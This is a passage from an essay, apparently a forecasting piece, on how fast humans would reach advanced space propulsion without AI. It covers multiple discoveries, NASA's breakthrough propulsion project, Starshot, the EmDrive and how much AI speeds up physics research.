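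Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can also hide real multiples. Suppose two teams publish the same breakthrough, and every later paper cites both papers and nothing older. Each of the two then scores 1, the maximum. But if one cites the other, the cited paper becomes one of its references, so all the later papers move from N_i to N_j and the citing paper's score drops to −1. The ten landmark papers on which the index differed most from Kim and colleagues' own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, though in some cases the "twins" were two papers by the same authors.

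Bikard, a researcher at the business school INSEAD, describes his stricter approach in INSEAD Knowledge. He looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side for the same point, and found 10,927 among the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses twin papers that received few citations. But being cited together in this way is much better evidence of a shared discovery than a shared reference is.

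### Independent people, shared circumstances

Even a perfect list of discoveries made independently by more than one person would not prove that those discoveries were inevitable. Ulkar Aghayeva argues in *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (Measure for Measure, 2024) that scientists who work independently of each other can still be influenced by what their field already believes. They learn the same theories and use similar instruments, so it is no surprise when they reach the same result. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, and Brooke notes that both also came from a country full of industrial competition. Their agreement shows that natural selection was within reach of a well-read Victorian naturalist, but it is much weaker evidence of what biologists would have concluded in a society without Malthus.

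Settling whether someone else would have made a discovery would require rerunning history. The technology writer Kevin Kelly accepts this in *Progression of the Inevitable*, but thinks the past offers partial substitutes, such as separate continents whose inhabitants developed technologies in a similar order. This is better evidence than two Victorians making the same discovery at about the same time, because people on different continents had little contact. However, it mostly concerns early technology, and modern physics has developed as a single worldwide effort.

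The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that citations to enemy papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics each year until the war ended, rather than continuing to make the same discoveries in parallel.

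The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed fields that American mathematicians had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When the barriers came down, he asked a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy finds no clear sign that access to Soviet work transformed American mathematics as a whole. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

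### Discoveries without a close rival

It is hard to identify discoveries that only one person would have made, because publication normally stops others from making them independently. The best candidates are therefore discoveries that people initially ignored. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same laws within months of each other. Some people consider Mendel clearly ahead of his time, since 34 years passed before anyone matched him. Others reply that genetics took off in 1900 and would have done so without him. Both can be right, since two people reported the laws in 1900 but nobody else had done so in the previous generation, even though the experiments needed little more than pea plants and patience.

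People disagree more about how soon someone else would have developed Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948. Norbert Wiener arrived at a similar measure of information in the same year, which suggests that the idea was within reach of others. Shannon's admirers answer that his paper also founded a field and solved many of its central problems, which more often takes several people about a decade. If they are right, someone else would soon have had the basic idea, but the finished theory would have taken years longer.

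General relativity may be the strongest candidate in physics for a discovery that no one else would have made soon. Einstein thought that special relativity, his theory of space and time without gravity, was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. He had far less competition on gravity. David Hilbert came very close to the final equations in 1915, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. Without Einstein, physicists might have waited decades for the theory, and proposals that depend on it, like Alcubierre's warp drive, would also have been delayed.

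Physicists would probably have reached general relativity eventually through particle physics, even if nobody had thought of curved spacetime. From the 1950s onwards, several physicists derived Einstein's equations by starting from a hypothetical particle that carries gravity, without assuming curved space. Already knowing the answer must have helped them, but their derivations are still a reason to think the theory could have been found this way.

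Even if someone else would eventually make a discovery, it can take a long time. Greek philosophers had worked out by the fourth century BC that the Earth is round. Chinese astronomers kept excellent records of the sky, but they seem to have learned this from abroad some 2,000 years later, even though the evidence was visible during every lunar eclipse.

### Could science have gone otherwise?

Philosophers debate a related question, whether a successful science would have to resemble ours. Inevitabilists hold that if a scientific result is correct, any successful investigation of the same subject will reach essentially the same result. Their claim doesn't cover whether anyone will investigate the subject, whether they will succeed, or how long it will take, so an inevitabilist could still expect humans never to build a fusion rocket.

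Contingentists think that a different but equally successful science was possible, perhaps a physics without quarks. Ian Hacking, whose work is discussed at length in Measure for Measure, explained why such a science might be stable. In laboratory research, scientists adjust their theories, instruments and ways of analysing data until all three fit together and support each other, which makes the whole very hard to overturn. Another scientific community might have started elsewhere and reached a different combination that worked just as well. Aghayeva points out that Hacking's account is compatible with both contingency and inevitability, because results may become nearly unavoidable once a science has matured, even if its path to maturity was an accident.

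This debate matters little for propulsion. Scientists with different concepts might not speak of momentum or atomic nuclei, but their rockets would need as much propellant as ours for the same exhaust speed and the same change in speed. The contingencies that matter for a baseline date are which problems people choose, how much money they get, and which designs attract support first.

### Clancy's middle position

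In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what would happen if we could replay human history. He borrows the idea from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who believed that replaying the history of life would lead to radically different creatures. Clancy expects the timing, order and details of technologies would change a great deal, but he suspects that the major paradigms, meaning the broad principles on which technologies operate, would tend to show up eventually.

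His case for large differences begins with the number of possible technologies. Inventors often combine existing parts, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three parts from 100 and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. People explore only a small and somewhat haphazard selection of these combinations. Some of the options they find gain an early lead, often by luck, and keep it because success attracts more money and engineers. The wartime and Soviet divergences are small-scale examples of technology developing differently.

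Different routes of discovery tend to converge for several reasons. Most combinations are probably useless, so there may be few good technologies even if the number of possible ones is vast. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, and scientists can find them through many lines of research. Inventors can also plan ahead, while evolution has to proceed by small steps that each survive. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris similarly argued against Gould that life has only a limited number of good ways to solve a problem.

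This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Merton's strong claim can't easily account for Soviet mathematics or the long neglect of Mendel's laws, and pure accident doesn't easily explain why different inventors so often arrive independently at the most important inventions. "Eventually" is the weakest part of this position, because the evidence on multiples mostly covers gaps of months or years, and a forecaster comparing 2045 with 2140 needs evidence about gaps of decades.

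### A law of nature and an engine design

If better propulsion depended on a new law of nature, humans would be looking for the same law as the AI and could reach it from several directions, as they might have with general relativity. The chance that they would never find it would depend mainly on whether they kept looking and could afford the necessary experiments. That chance would be higher for a law whose effects appear only under conditions nobody has a reason to create. The historical records include only human rivals, so we can't use them to estimate how far people would trail behind an AI that is better than all of them.

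Two inventors are much less likely to arrive at the same engine design than at the same principle. Whittle's first jet engine burned liquid fuel and von Ohain's burned hydrogen gas, though both worked on the same principle. If a superhuman AI designed a fusion rocket with thousands of unusual parts, human engineers would almost certainly never produce the same one. That wouldn't show that we needed the AI, because a different fusion rocket could do the same job.

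The baseline should therefore be the date when human engineers would first complete any engine that removes the limit in question. Suppose that 20 different designs could take a ship to a tenth of light speed, and that human engineers have a 10% chance of completing each one by 2140. If the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that they will complete at least one by then. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since the designs might all need a lightweight reactor that nobody can build. If the designs all succeed or fail together, the chance of completing at least one is only 10%.

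## How fast propulsion research moves without AI

Whether human engineers would complete one of those 20 designs by 2140 depends partly on how hard they try, and hardly anyone has tried to develop the most ambitious kinds of propulsion. NASA's search for new propulsion physics cost less than $2 million, and the best-known private plan to reach another star stalled before anyone built a full-size laser or sail.

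### NASA's search for new physics

The Breakthrough Propulsion Physics Project ran from 1996 to 2002. Published figures for its total budget range from $1.2 million to $1.7 million. The higher figure comes from NASA's *Funding in jeopardy for Breakthrough Propulsion Physics (BPP)* (2002), a notice to prospective grant applicants. The budget covered five outside projects, two tasks inside NASA and one minor grant, which cost around $200,000 each on average, at most.

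In *Assessing Potential Propulsion Breakthroughs* (2005), Millis explains how the project he managed chose what to fund. Reviewers could not tell in advance whether a strange idea would work, so they judged whether the proposed task would produce a result that other researchers could rely on. A task that showed an idea didn't work still counted as a success. Each task was meant to answer one immediate question within one to three years.

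Millis reviewed 14 lines of research, including some that other organisations had funded. Six had failed. One was the oscillation thruster, in which weights move quickly one way and slowly back. The quick stroke overcomes friction with the floor and the slow one doesn't, so the device creeps forward and seems to propel itself. Without friction it would only rock back and forth. Another was the "lifter", a high-voltage device that some inventors took for antigravity, although it only blows air downwards.

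Four lines of research remained unresolved, including James Woodward's claim that electromagnetic fields can make an object's inertia fluctuate. The last four left room for further work, mostly on the properties of empty space and the origin of inertia. At least two of the puzzles Millis listed there have since turned out to be ordinary physics. In 2012, researchers traced the unexplained slowing of the Pioneer space probes to heat the probes gave off unevenly. In 2023, physicists at CERN found that antimatter falls downwards, like ordinary matter.

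The project ended for lack of money while it still had questions to pursue. In 2002, NASA asked the project to return 21% of its funds for that year and put the next call for proposals on hold. According to the notice, managers had given no reason, but the cuts affected all of the agency's research on revolutionary space transport. The hoped-for budget was about $600,000 a year.

A NASA centre in Alabama was meanwhile testing a claim by Eugene Podkletnov, who had reported in 1992 that a spinning superconductor partly shielded objects from gravity. The test had cost about $1.4 million by 2002. nirgal (2003), in *Funding has been cut for NASA's BPPP!*, a thread on the New Mars forum, quotes a progress report from that September. A contractor had made the 12-inch discs and turned one slowly, but there was no money to spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute and finish the test. It took 11 years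 to answer this fairly simple question. In 2003, a privately funded team published a test using equipment 50 times as sensitive as Podkletnov's and found no shielding.

### Breakthrough Starshot

In 2016, the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million towards proving that lasers could send tiny probes to Alpha Centauri. About 100 million small lasers on the ground would combine into a 100-gigawatt beam and push each probe's sail to a fifth of light speed within minutes. The trip would take a little over 20 years.

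Most of the pledged money never appeared. In Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, Philip Lubin, the physicist whose roadmap had won Milner over, estimates that the project spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026) calls that figure absurd and estimates $25 million, which would still leave three-quarters of the pledge unspent. Benford, who led the sail team for several years, also objects to reports that the project is dead. He says it paused in 2024 to find wider support, after meeting its first goal of checking for insurmountable obstacles. But the final report remains unpublished, and the team has moved on to other work.

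Starshot made theoretical progress. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) describes sails whose shape or surface pattern steers them back to the middle of the beam, and a way to correct the beam for the twinkling of the atmosphere. Benford also says the planned laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. Laboratories have synchronised tens of lasers, and the array needs 100 million. Engineers have assembled the leading sail material, silicon nitride, in pieces a few millimetres across, but the sail must be four or five metres wide. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, December 2026) reported a new ultrathin sail material, but nobody has built a craft that could make the journey.

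Price may be a bigger obstacle than physics. Kelvin Long, a physicist who joined Starshot early, told Scientific American that laser power costs about $100 per watt and needs to fall to between one and five cents. At today's price, 100 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion, compared with $1 billion at one cent per watt. Long thinks a launch is perhaps 30 or 40 years away, and Lubin expects 30 to 50 years of very hard work by many people.

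### Nuclear rockets

Nuclear thermal propulsion has received far more money and still has not flown. Between 1955 and 1973 the United States spent more than a billion dollars on it and ran reactor engines on test stands in Nevada, then cancelled the programme. Several more programmes have started and stopped since. The latest, DRACO, began in 2020 at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and NASA joined in 2023. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes DRACO's end in 2025 to the high cost of experiments and the difficulty of safe ground tests.

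Cheaper conventional rockets also weakened the case for DRACO. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025), an official says that as launch costs fell, the engine's efficiency looked less and less worth the cost of development. Saving propellant is worth less when it costs less to put propellant into orbit. Progress in an old technology can therefore push back the baseline date of its replacement.

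Funding can also return quickly. NASA's budget request for fiscal 2026, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, included no money for nuclear thermal or nuclear electric propulsion. By the following spring, NASA had announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, an uncrewed nuclear electric spacecraft bound for Mars. Its reactor will generate at least 20 kilowatts of electricity to ionise a gas and expel it. This method uses little propellant but produces very low thrust. In October, NASA (2026) was aiming for a 2028 launch, and in November NASA (2026) announced that the design had passed a major review. The United States has put only one reactor into orbit, 61 years ago according to Aviation Week's *Space Nuclear Ambitions Face A Defining Test*. The Soviet Union launched dozens, so the long American gap owes more to changing budgets and priorities than to missing knowledge.

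Fusion rockets are much further behind. A few small companies are working on them, including Britain's Pulsar Fusion, which unveiled a design called Sunbird in 2025. Most fusion money goes to power stations. Rockets could use some of the magnets and fuel technology developed for those, but power stations don't need to be light.

### Twenty years of the EmDrive

The EmDrive is a useful case because its history is on record from idea to refutation. Around 2000, the British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed that microwaves in a closed, tapered metal cavity would push harder on the wide end than on the narrow one, propelling the cavity. This would violate the conservation of momentum, but Shawyer reported thrust from several prototypes, and a Chinese team later did too.

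In November 2016, Eagleworks, a small NASA laboratory led by Harold White, published a paper reporting a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt in a vacuum chamber, about 360 times the push of a light beam of the same power. But the test used at most 80 watts, so the force was about a tenth of a millinewton, the weight of ten milligrams. Many things can move a sensitive balance by that much. Millis, Hathaway and colleagues reviewed the paper soon afterwards and thought there was too little information to tell whether the effect was real. Three years later, Millis still had no definitive results to report, though the methods were improving (*Marc Millis*, 2019).

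One of the 2016 reviewers, Martin Tajmar, ran the tests in Dresden that settled the matter. In 2018, his team found that the force hardly changed even when they cut the microwave power reaching the cavity to a tiny fraction. They suspected that current in the cables was interacting with Earth's magnetic field. They then ran the device from its own battery and rebuilt the balance. By 2021 they could reproduce a thrust like the one Eagleworks had reported, and make it vanish by hanging the cavity differently. The apparent thrust arose because the cavity warmed and its mount warped, which shifted the balance's zero point. Any remaining thrust was smaller than that of a light beam of equal power.

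| Years | What took up most of the time | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| About 1999–2001 | Thinking and finding money | Shawyer develops the idea, founds a company and wins a government grant |
| 2001–2006 | Building | Shawyer makes prototypes and reports thrust |
| 2006–2013 | Waiting for independent tests | Few laboratories take an interest; the Chinese team reports thrust |
| 2013–2016 | Building and measuring | Eagleworks tests its own cavity and publishes |
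| 2015–2021 | Removing measurement error | The Dresden team finds and eliminates false signals |

The divisions are rough and some work overlapped, but thinking took perhaps two of the 22 years and tracking down errors about six. Laboratories can confirm a discovery with a strong signal much faster. Other laboratories reproduced Wilhelm Röntgen's X-rays within weeks of his announcement. A real but tiny propulsion effect would probably go through the same slow process as the EmDrive, because experimenters would have to rule out the same false signals before anyone believed it.

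### Why progress gets more expensive

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity, defined as a field's rate of improvement divided by its effective number of researchers, which is calculated from research spending and wages. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. Across the US economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years, even though new fields keep replacing old ones.

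If research productivity halves every 13 years, a field has to double its workforce every 13 years to keep improving at the same rate. With a fixed workforce, all the field's future progress would add up to about 19 years' worth at today's pace. That calculation assumes that ideas get harder to find as time passes. If they get harder to find only as researchers use up the easier ones, progress with a fixed workforce would slow down but never stop.

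Chemical rockets fit the pattern of a mature field. Hydrogen engines already had exhaust speeds of around 4.2 km/s in the 1960s, and engineers have raised that by less than 10% since. But the cost of reaching orbit has fallen sharply, largely because of reusable boosters, so how fast the field seems to be moving depends on the measure. So few people have worked on sails and fusion rockets that many of the easier results may still be available, and new researchers may not face the diminishing returns seen in the chip industry.

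Researchers also dispute whether science is producing fewer breakthroughs. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) applied the disruption index to 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents, counting citations over the first five years. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite a paper without citing its predecessors. The average score for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, and the average score for patents fell by more than three-quarters in every category between 1980 and 2010. Titles also shifted from verbs such as "produce" and "determine" to verbs such as "improve" and "use".

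Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that missing data had created most of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references alongside it, so the paper gets the maximum disruption score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common among older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Park's team replied that the decline remains after they allow for these papers. They also rely partly on the vocabulary of paper titles, which doesn't depend on reference data, but changes in vocabulary are weak evidence about breakthroughs.

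In the same paper, Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while total output grew enormously. This result matters more than the average score for estimating when a new engine would arrive without AI, because an engine needs perhaps a handful of breakthroughs, however many routine papers appear alongside them. A steady number each year would mean that science has kept up its pace of major discoveries, though with rapidly growing effort.

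### Estimating a hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If the rate is a constant h, the chance that the discovery is still unmade after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t ≈ e^(−ht)

and the median wait is about 0.69/h. A rate of 1% a year gives a median wait of 69 years, and a rate of 0.1% gives almost 700.

Real hazard rates change over time. The chances given earlier for the invented engine (20% by 2080, 50% by 2140, 75% by 2300, otherwise never) imply a hazard rate of about 0.4% a year until 2080, 0.8% until 2140, 0.4% until 2300, and zero after that. A forecaster who writes the forecast this way has to explain why the annual rate should double after 2080.

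Nobody has built a warp drive in the 32 years since Alcubierre's paper, but we can infer little from this about the yearly chance of success. If that chance had been 9%, there would have been only a 5% chance of going 32 years without one, so we can be fairly confident that it was lower. We can't tell from the record whether it was 3% or 0.003%.

Effort is a better measure than years, because a year in which nobody works on a problem hardly tests it. In the simplest model, the chance of a breakthrough per year is h = λE, where E is the effort per year and λ is the chance of success per unit of effort. Even if research produced one breakthrough per million dollars on average, NASA's $1.7 million project would still have had an 18% chance of finding nothing. Physicists have good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, but those reasons come from the conservation laws and the energy conditions,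 not from the project's record.

Past progress is a better guide when engineers know what they still need. By Long's figures, laser prices have to fall by a factor of between 2,000 and 10,000 for Starshot, which takes 11 to 13 halvings. That will take 33 to 40 years if prices halve every three years, in line with his estimate, or 55 to 66 years if they halve every five. The chance of a Starshot launch in any given year is therefore close to zero for the next decade or two, then rises as lasers become affordable. Assuming a constant yearly chance would greatly overstate the probability of an early launch.

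Expert forecasts can account for obstacles that have no price trend, but they often assume that someone pays for the work. Lubin's forecast of 30 to 50 years depends on an effort he compares to the Manhattan Project on steroids. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government or company commits to such an effort, and that the work then takes 40 years. The median start would be 34 years away and the median launch 74 years away, around 2100, so nearly half of the wait would be for funding. If funding began today, the launch would come in about 2066.

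Such forecasts also come mostly from people who chose to work on the problem, so they may be optimistic. According to Long, Milner had hoped for a launch within 20 years. A forecaster should widen the range to allow for possible optimism.

### Gains from attention

A low hazard rate can mean that a problem is hard or that few people are working on it. Breakthrough propulsion has clearly suffered from neglect. *I2 Grants Solicitation 2020* (2020) states that no public or private organisation actively and consistently funds research on it. Professors need papers and grants to win tenure, so they have good reason to work on something else, and students also go where the funding is.

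If superhuman AI arrived together with a large propulsion budget, people could easily credit the AI with gains that the money alone could have produced. The rates below are invented.

| Who does the research | Spending per year | Hazard rate per year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, as now | $2 million | 0.2% | About 350 years |
| Human researchers, well funded | $2 billion | 2% | About 35 years |
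| Superhuman AI, well funded | $2 billion | 4% | About 17 years |

AI itself cuts the median wait by about 18 years. The top and bottom rows differ by about 330 years, but human researchers with the same budget would have cut the wait by about 315. In this example, a thousand times more money raises the hazard rate only tenfold, because large teams duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

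A fair objection is that nobody was going to give human researchers $2 billion a year. If investors provided the money only because AI made success look likely, then AI brought the engine forward by the full 330 years. The smaller figure is the right one for a government deciding how to spend $2 billion, because the government could hire human researchers instead.

Some neglect is also sensible. Sealed thrusters get little money because almost every physicist expects them to fail. For other projects, the best plan may be to wait. Edwin Turner, a Princeton astrophysicist who joined Starshot at its start, doubts that people 200 years ago could have done anything useful towards today's major technologies. Benford hopes that self-driving cars and other products will make lasers cheap. If they do, much of the money spent on a giant array today would buy parts that will later cost a tiny fraction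 as much. But large orders might themselves bring prices down, as they have for solar panels.

Extra money would probably help nuclear thermal rockets most, because engineers already ran the engines on the ground half a century ago. A better design from an AI would not, on its own, have saved DRACO unless it also made the engine much cheaper to develop and test.

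## How much AI speeds up theory and design

Propulsion research involves a lot of calculation, such as working out whether a warp bubble is stable or how a magnetic field holds a plasma. AI can now do much of this work. It is much less clear whether AI can also choose which calculations matter or find a new law of physics.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run code and search the web. A typical problem would take a world expert in the right specialty about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

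Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors supplied results from their private notes, but more often they altered a problem from one of their recent papers. In one case, the published calculation was for a black hole in five dimensions, and the new problem was to find a similar result in four. Suvrat Raju, a co-author of the original paper, took about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other qualified experts would have needed several days before modern agents existed.

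A computer graded only the final answers. Where an answer would have been a formula, the team added specific values to the question so the agent had to return a number. Each agent attempted every problem once with web access and once without, from a single prompt with no hints. Most problems had an eight-hour limit.

| Agent | Correct with web access | Correct without | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
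| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list price |

Astra's run cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It missed one problem, which no agent solved. That problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended answer only loosely fit the terms of the question.

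Astra at first appeared to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that the team then showed it the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra's response was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts found subtle errors in their own work and, after correcting them, got Astra's answers. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but not lower it, though this bias is probably small because two faulty calculations would rarely produce the same hard-to-guess number.

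The 98% score comes from one attempt at each of 50 problems, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked to the companies that train the models.

The scores measure accuracy, not speed. An agent that finishes within eight hours is at least as fast as an expert who needs a day, but the larger gain comes from covering more problems. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, while a laboratory can run copies of Astra on all of them at once.

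A model can also reach a correct final answer through a weak argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded the steps as well as the answers. The five models it tested solved between 49% and 68% of problems that asked them to derive published results. When the problems changed the theoretical conditions and the models had no tools, the range widened to between 19% and 74%. Tools helped four of the five, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. Such a gap would matter a great deal in a proof that some class of warp drives is impossible.

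Low scores can be misleading too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists regraded leading physics benchmarks by hand. They found that the evaluations were broken and that the best models scored close to the maximum.

### What physicists say about their own work

Physicists' accounts suggest much larger speed-ups, but they are anecdotes, and people are more likely to share the striking ones. In October 2026, a Turkish physicist posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of a PhD thesis in 10 hours. The original work had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. If that year contained 2,000 working hours, Claude was about 200 times faster. But Claude was repeating a calculation already known to be possible, and the thesis may have been in its training data.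 A doctoral student also spends much of the year on false starts.

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the benchmark's faulty answers, told Kagan-Kans that he keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day. He now has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and gets comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI, which makes Astra, gives him a free subscription. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading theorists, said that AI helps with calculations that were once perhaps too long. That gain doesn't show up as a speed-up, because nobody would have started the work without AI.

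Faster calculation can save a theory project at most the time it spends on calculation. If calculating takes 60% of a theorist's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the theorist finishes 2.5 times as fast. To go beyond that, AI would also have to help choose the problem, set it up and interpret the answer.

### The fusion conjecture

In September 2026, mathematicians using AI models disproved a 59-year-old conjecture about fusion. A month later, news stories credited the result to Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, whose models the mathematicians had not used. *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasted decades of stalled human effort with a few hours of AI.

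Many fusion devices use magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart, in the shape of a ring. A tokamak is nearly the same all the way round, while a stellarator has a twisted, uneven shape. For the plasma to stay still, the magnetic force has to balance the pressure at every point:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p, with ∇ · B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The second equation means that magnetic field lines never begin or end. The first implies that each line stays on a surface of constant pressure. Ideally these surfaces are nested tubes, with the highest pressure at the centre.

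In 1967, the mathematician Harold Grad argued that smooth solutions of this kind were very unlikely to exist unless the ring had a symmetry, such as being the same all the way round. By 1985 he was claiming, more specifically, that apart from the symmetric exceptions, no family of solutions varies smoothly as a parameter changes. The difficulty arises on surfaces where the field lines close on themselves. The equations impose an extra condition there, which without symmetry seemed to force the pressure to level off. Such surfaces can be packed so densely that the pressure could not change smoothly between them.

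*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) disproved the conjecture in September. The mathematicians had set up the problem in July and written a detailed roadmap for building a solution. With their continuous guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in the technical details and wrote a version of the proof that a computer could check. The solutions repeat a fixed number of times around the ring and have no other symmetry. However, their magnetic field drops to zero along the centre of the plasma, so they would be poor models of a real device.

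Matt Landreman, a plasma physicist at the University of Maryland, soon found much simpler examples with GPT-6 Astra Pro. Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, writes them as explicit formulas. One family starts from a round field, B₀, whose rate of change along its own field lines is

(B₀ · ∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z)

A field can balance a pressure whenever this quantity is the gradient of some function, as it is here. Stretching the whole field, both the positions and the arrows, by one factor along x and another along y leaves the right-hand side of the equation unchanged, so the stretched field still balances a pressure, but it is no longer round. The surfaces of the round field are a special case of surfaces that a Soviet physicist described in 1968. The ingredients had therefore been available for almost as long as the conjecture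 had existed, and a good student could check the argument in an afternoon. Landreman confirmed every equation by hand.

Google announced Argon on 13 October in Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Від квантових алгоритмів до термоядерного синтезу* (2026), the model worked with University of Maryland scientists to find new solutions. Qué!'s *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear* (2026) adds that it found candidates within hours and that people verified each step. Argon therefore added to counterexamples that were already known. In November, *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extended the result to plasmas whose ring is tied in any knot, with no symmetry.

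Comparing 59 years with a few hours greatly exaggerates the speed-up. Few people worked on the conjecture for most of that time, and human researchers had recently come close to disproving it. In 2025, Theodore Drivas and colleagues built smooth solutions with no continuous symmetry in a repeating cylinder, though not in a ring. Without AI, someone might have disproved the conjecture within a few years.

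None of this changes the design of a reactor or an engine. Two of the main programs that simulate stellarators, VMEC and DESC, already assumed nested surfaces, so engineers had been designing stellarators as if Grad were wrong. Landreman finds it reassuring that strongly asymmetric plasmas with perfect surfaces can exist in principle, and expects the formulas to be useful for testing the simulation programs. The formulas don't show whether the plasma would be stable or how fast it would lose heat.

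### How AI designs an experiment

AI can also help design the experiments that test a theory. As a student in Vienna, Mario Krenn was in a group that could not find an equipment setup to demonstrate a quantum effect. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he spent a few hours writing a program to search for one and left it running overnight. By the next day, it had proposed a solution. In September 2026, Krenn and an international team reviewed this approach in *Nature*. In several areas of physics, AI has proposed experiments that allow more precise results than the ones people had designed.

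The method has five steps:

1. Search space: researchers describe the available parts mathematically, such as lasers, mirrors and detectors, along with the ways to connect them.
2. Simulator: a program uses known physics to calculate what any given arrangement would do.
3. Objective: researchers choose a score, such as how precisely the arrangement measures some quantity.
4. Search: an algorithm tries arrangements and looks for ones with higher scores.
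5. Interpretation: people work out why the winning arrangement succeeds, whether they can build it, and whether the same trick would work elsewhere.

There are usually far too many possible designs to try them all. With 20 kinds of part and ten places to put them, there are about 10 trillion arrangements. A computer that simulated a million a second would need four months to try them all, and adding an eleventh place would increase that to more than six years. Practical algorithms therefore use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next.

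Engineers could use the same method to design a fusion rocket's magnetic nozzle, which directs hot plasma out of the back. They would search over the magnets' positions and currents, using a simulator to track the plasma, and the objective might be thrust per kilogram. Exact solutions like Landreman's help because engineers can check a simulator against a known answer.

An AI's design can only be as good as the simulator it uses. A program designing a better test of the EmDrive would have avoided the false thrust, which came from the mount warping as it heated up, only if someone had included heat and the mount in the simulation. A simulator that conserves momentum will never show a sealed thruster working, although AI could use it to design a very sensitive test of one.

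### From solving problems to finding laws

All of these successes began with known equations. Even OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined concerned a theory physicists already had. Chandra and colleagues, also writing in October, note that AI agents have solved famous problems in mathematics, including one about whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. But autonomous agents had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics by then. They explain that physicists have to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations before there is a well-defined problem to solve.

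Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that larger models won't automatically learn to do those earlier steps. Most machine-learning systems learn to predict data whose categories people have already chosen. In 1849, the physician William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners in low-lying districts, and blamed bad air that collected there. The real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths very well, but it would never have found a microbe that nobody had recorded. More recently, researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately without learning anything like a law of gravity.

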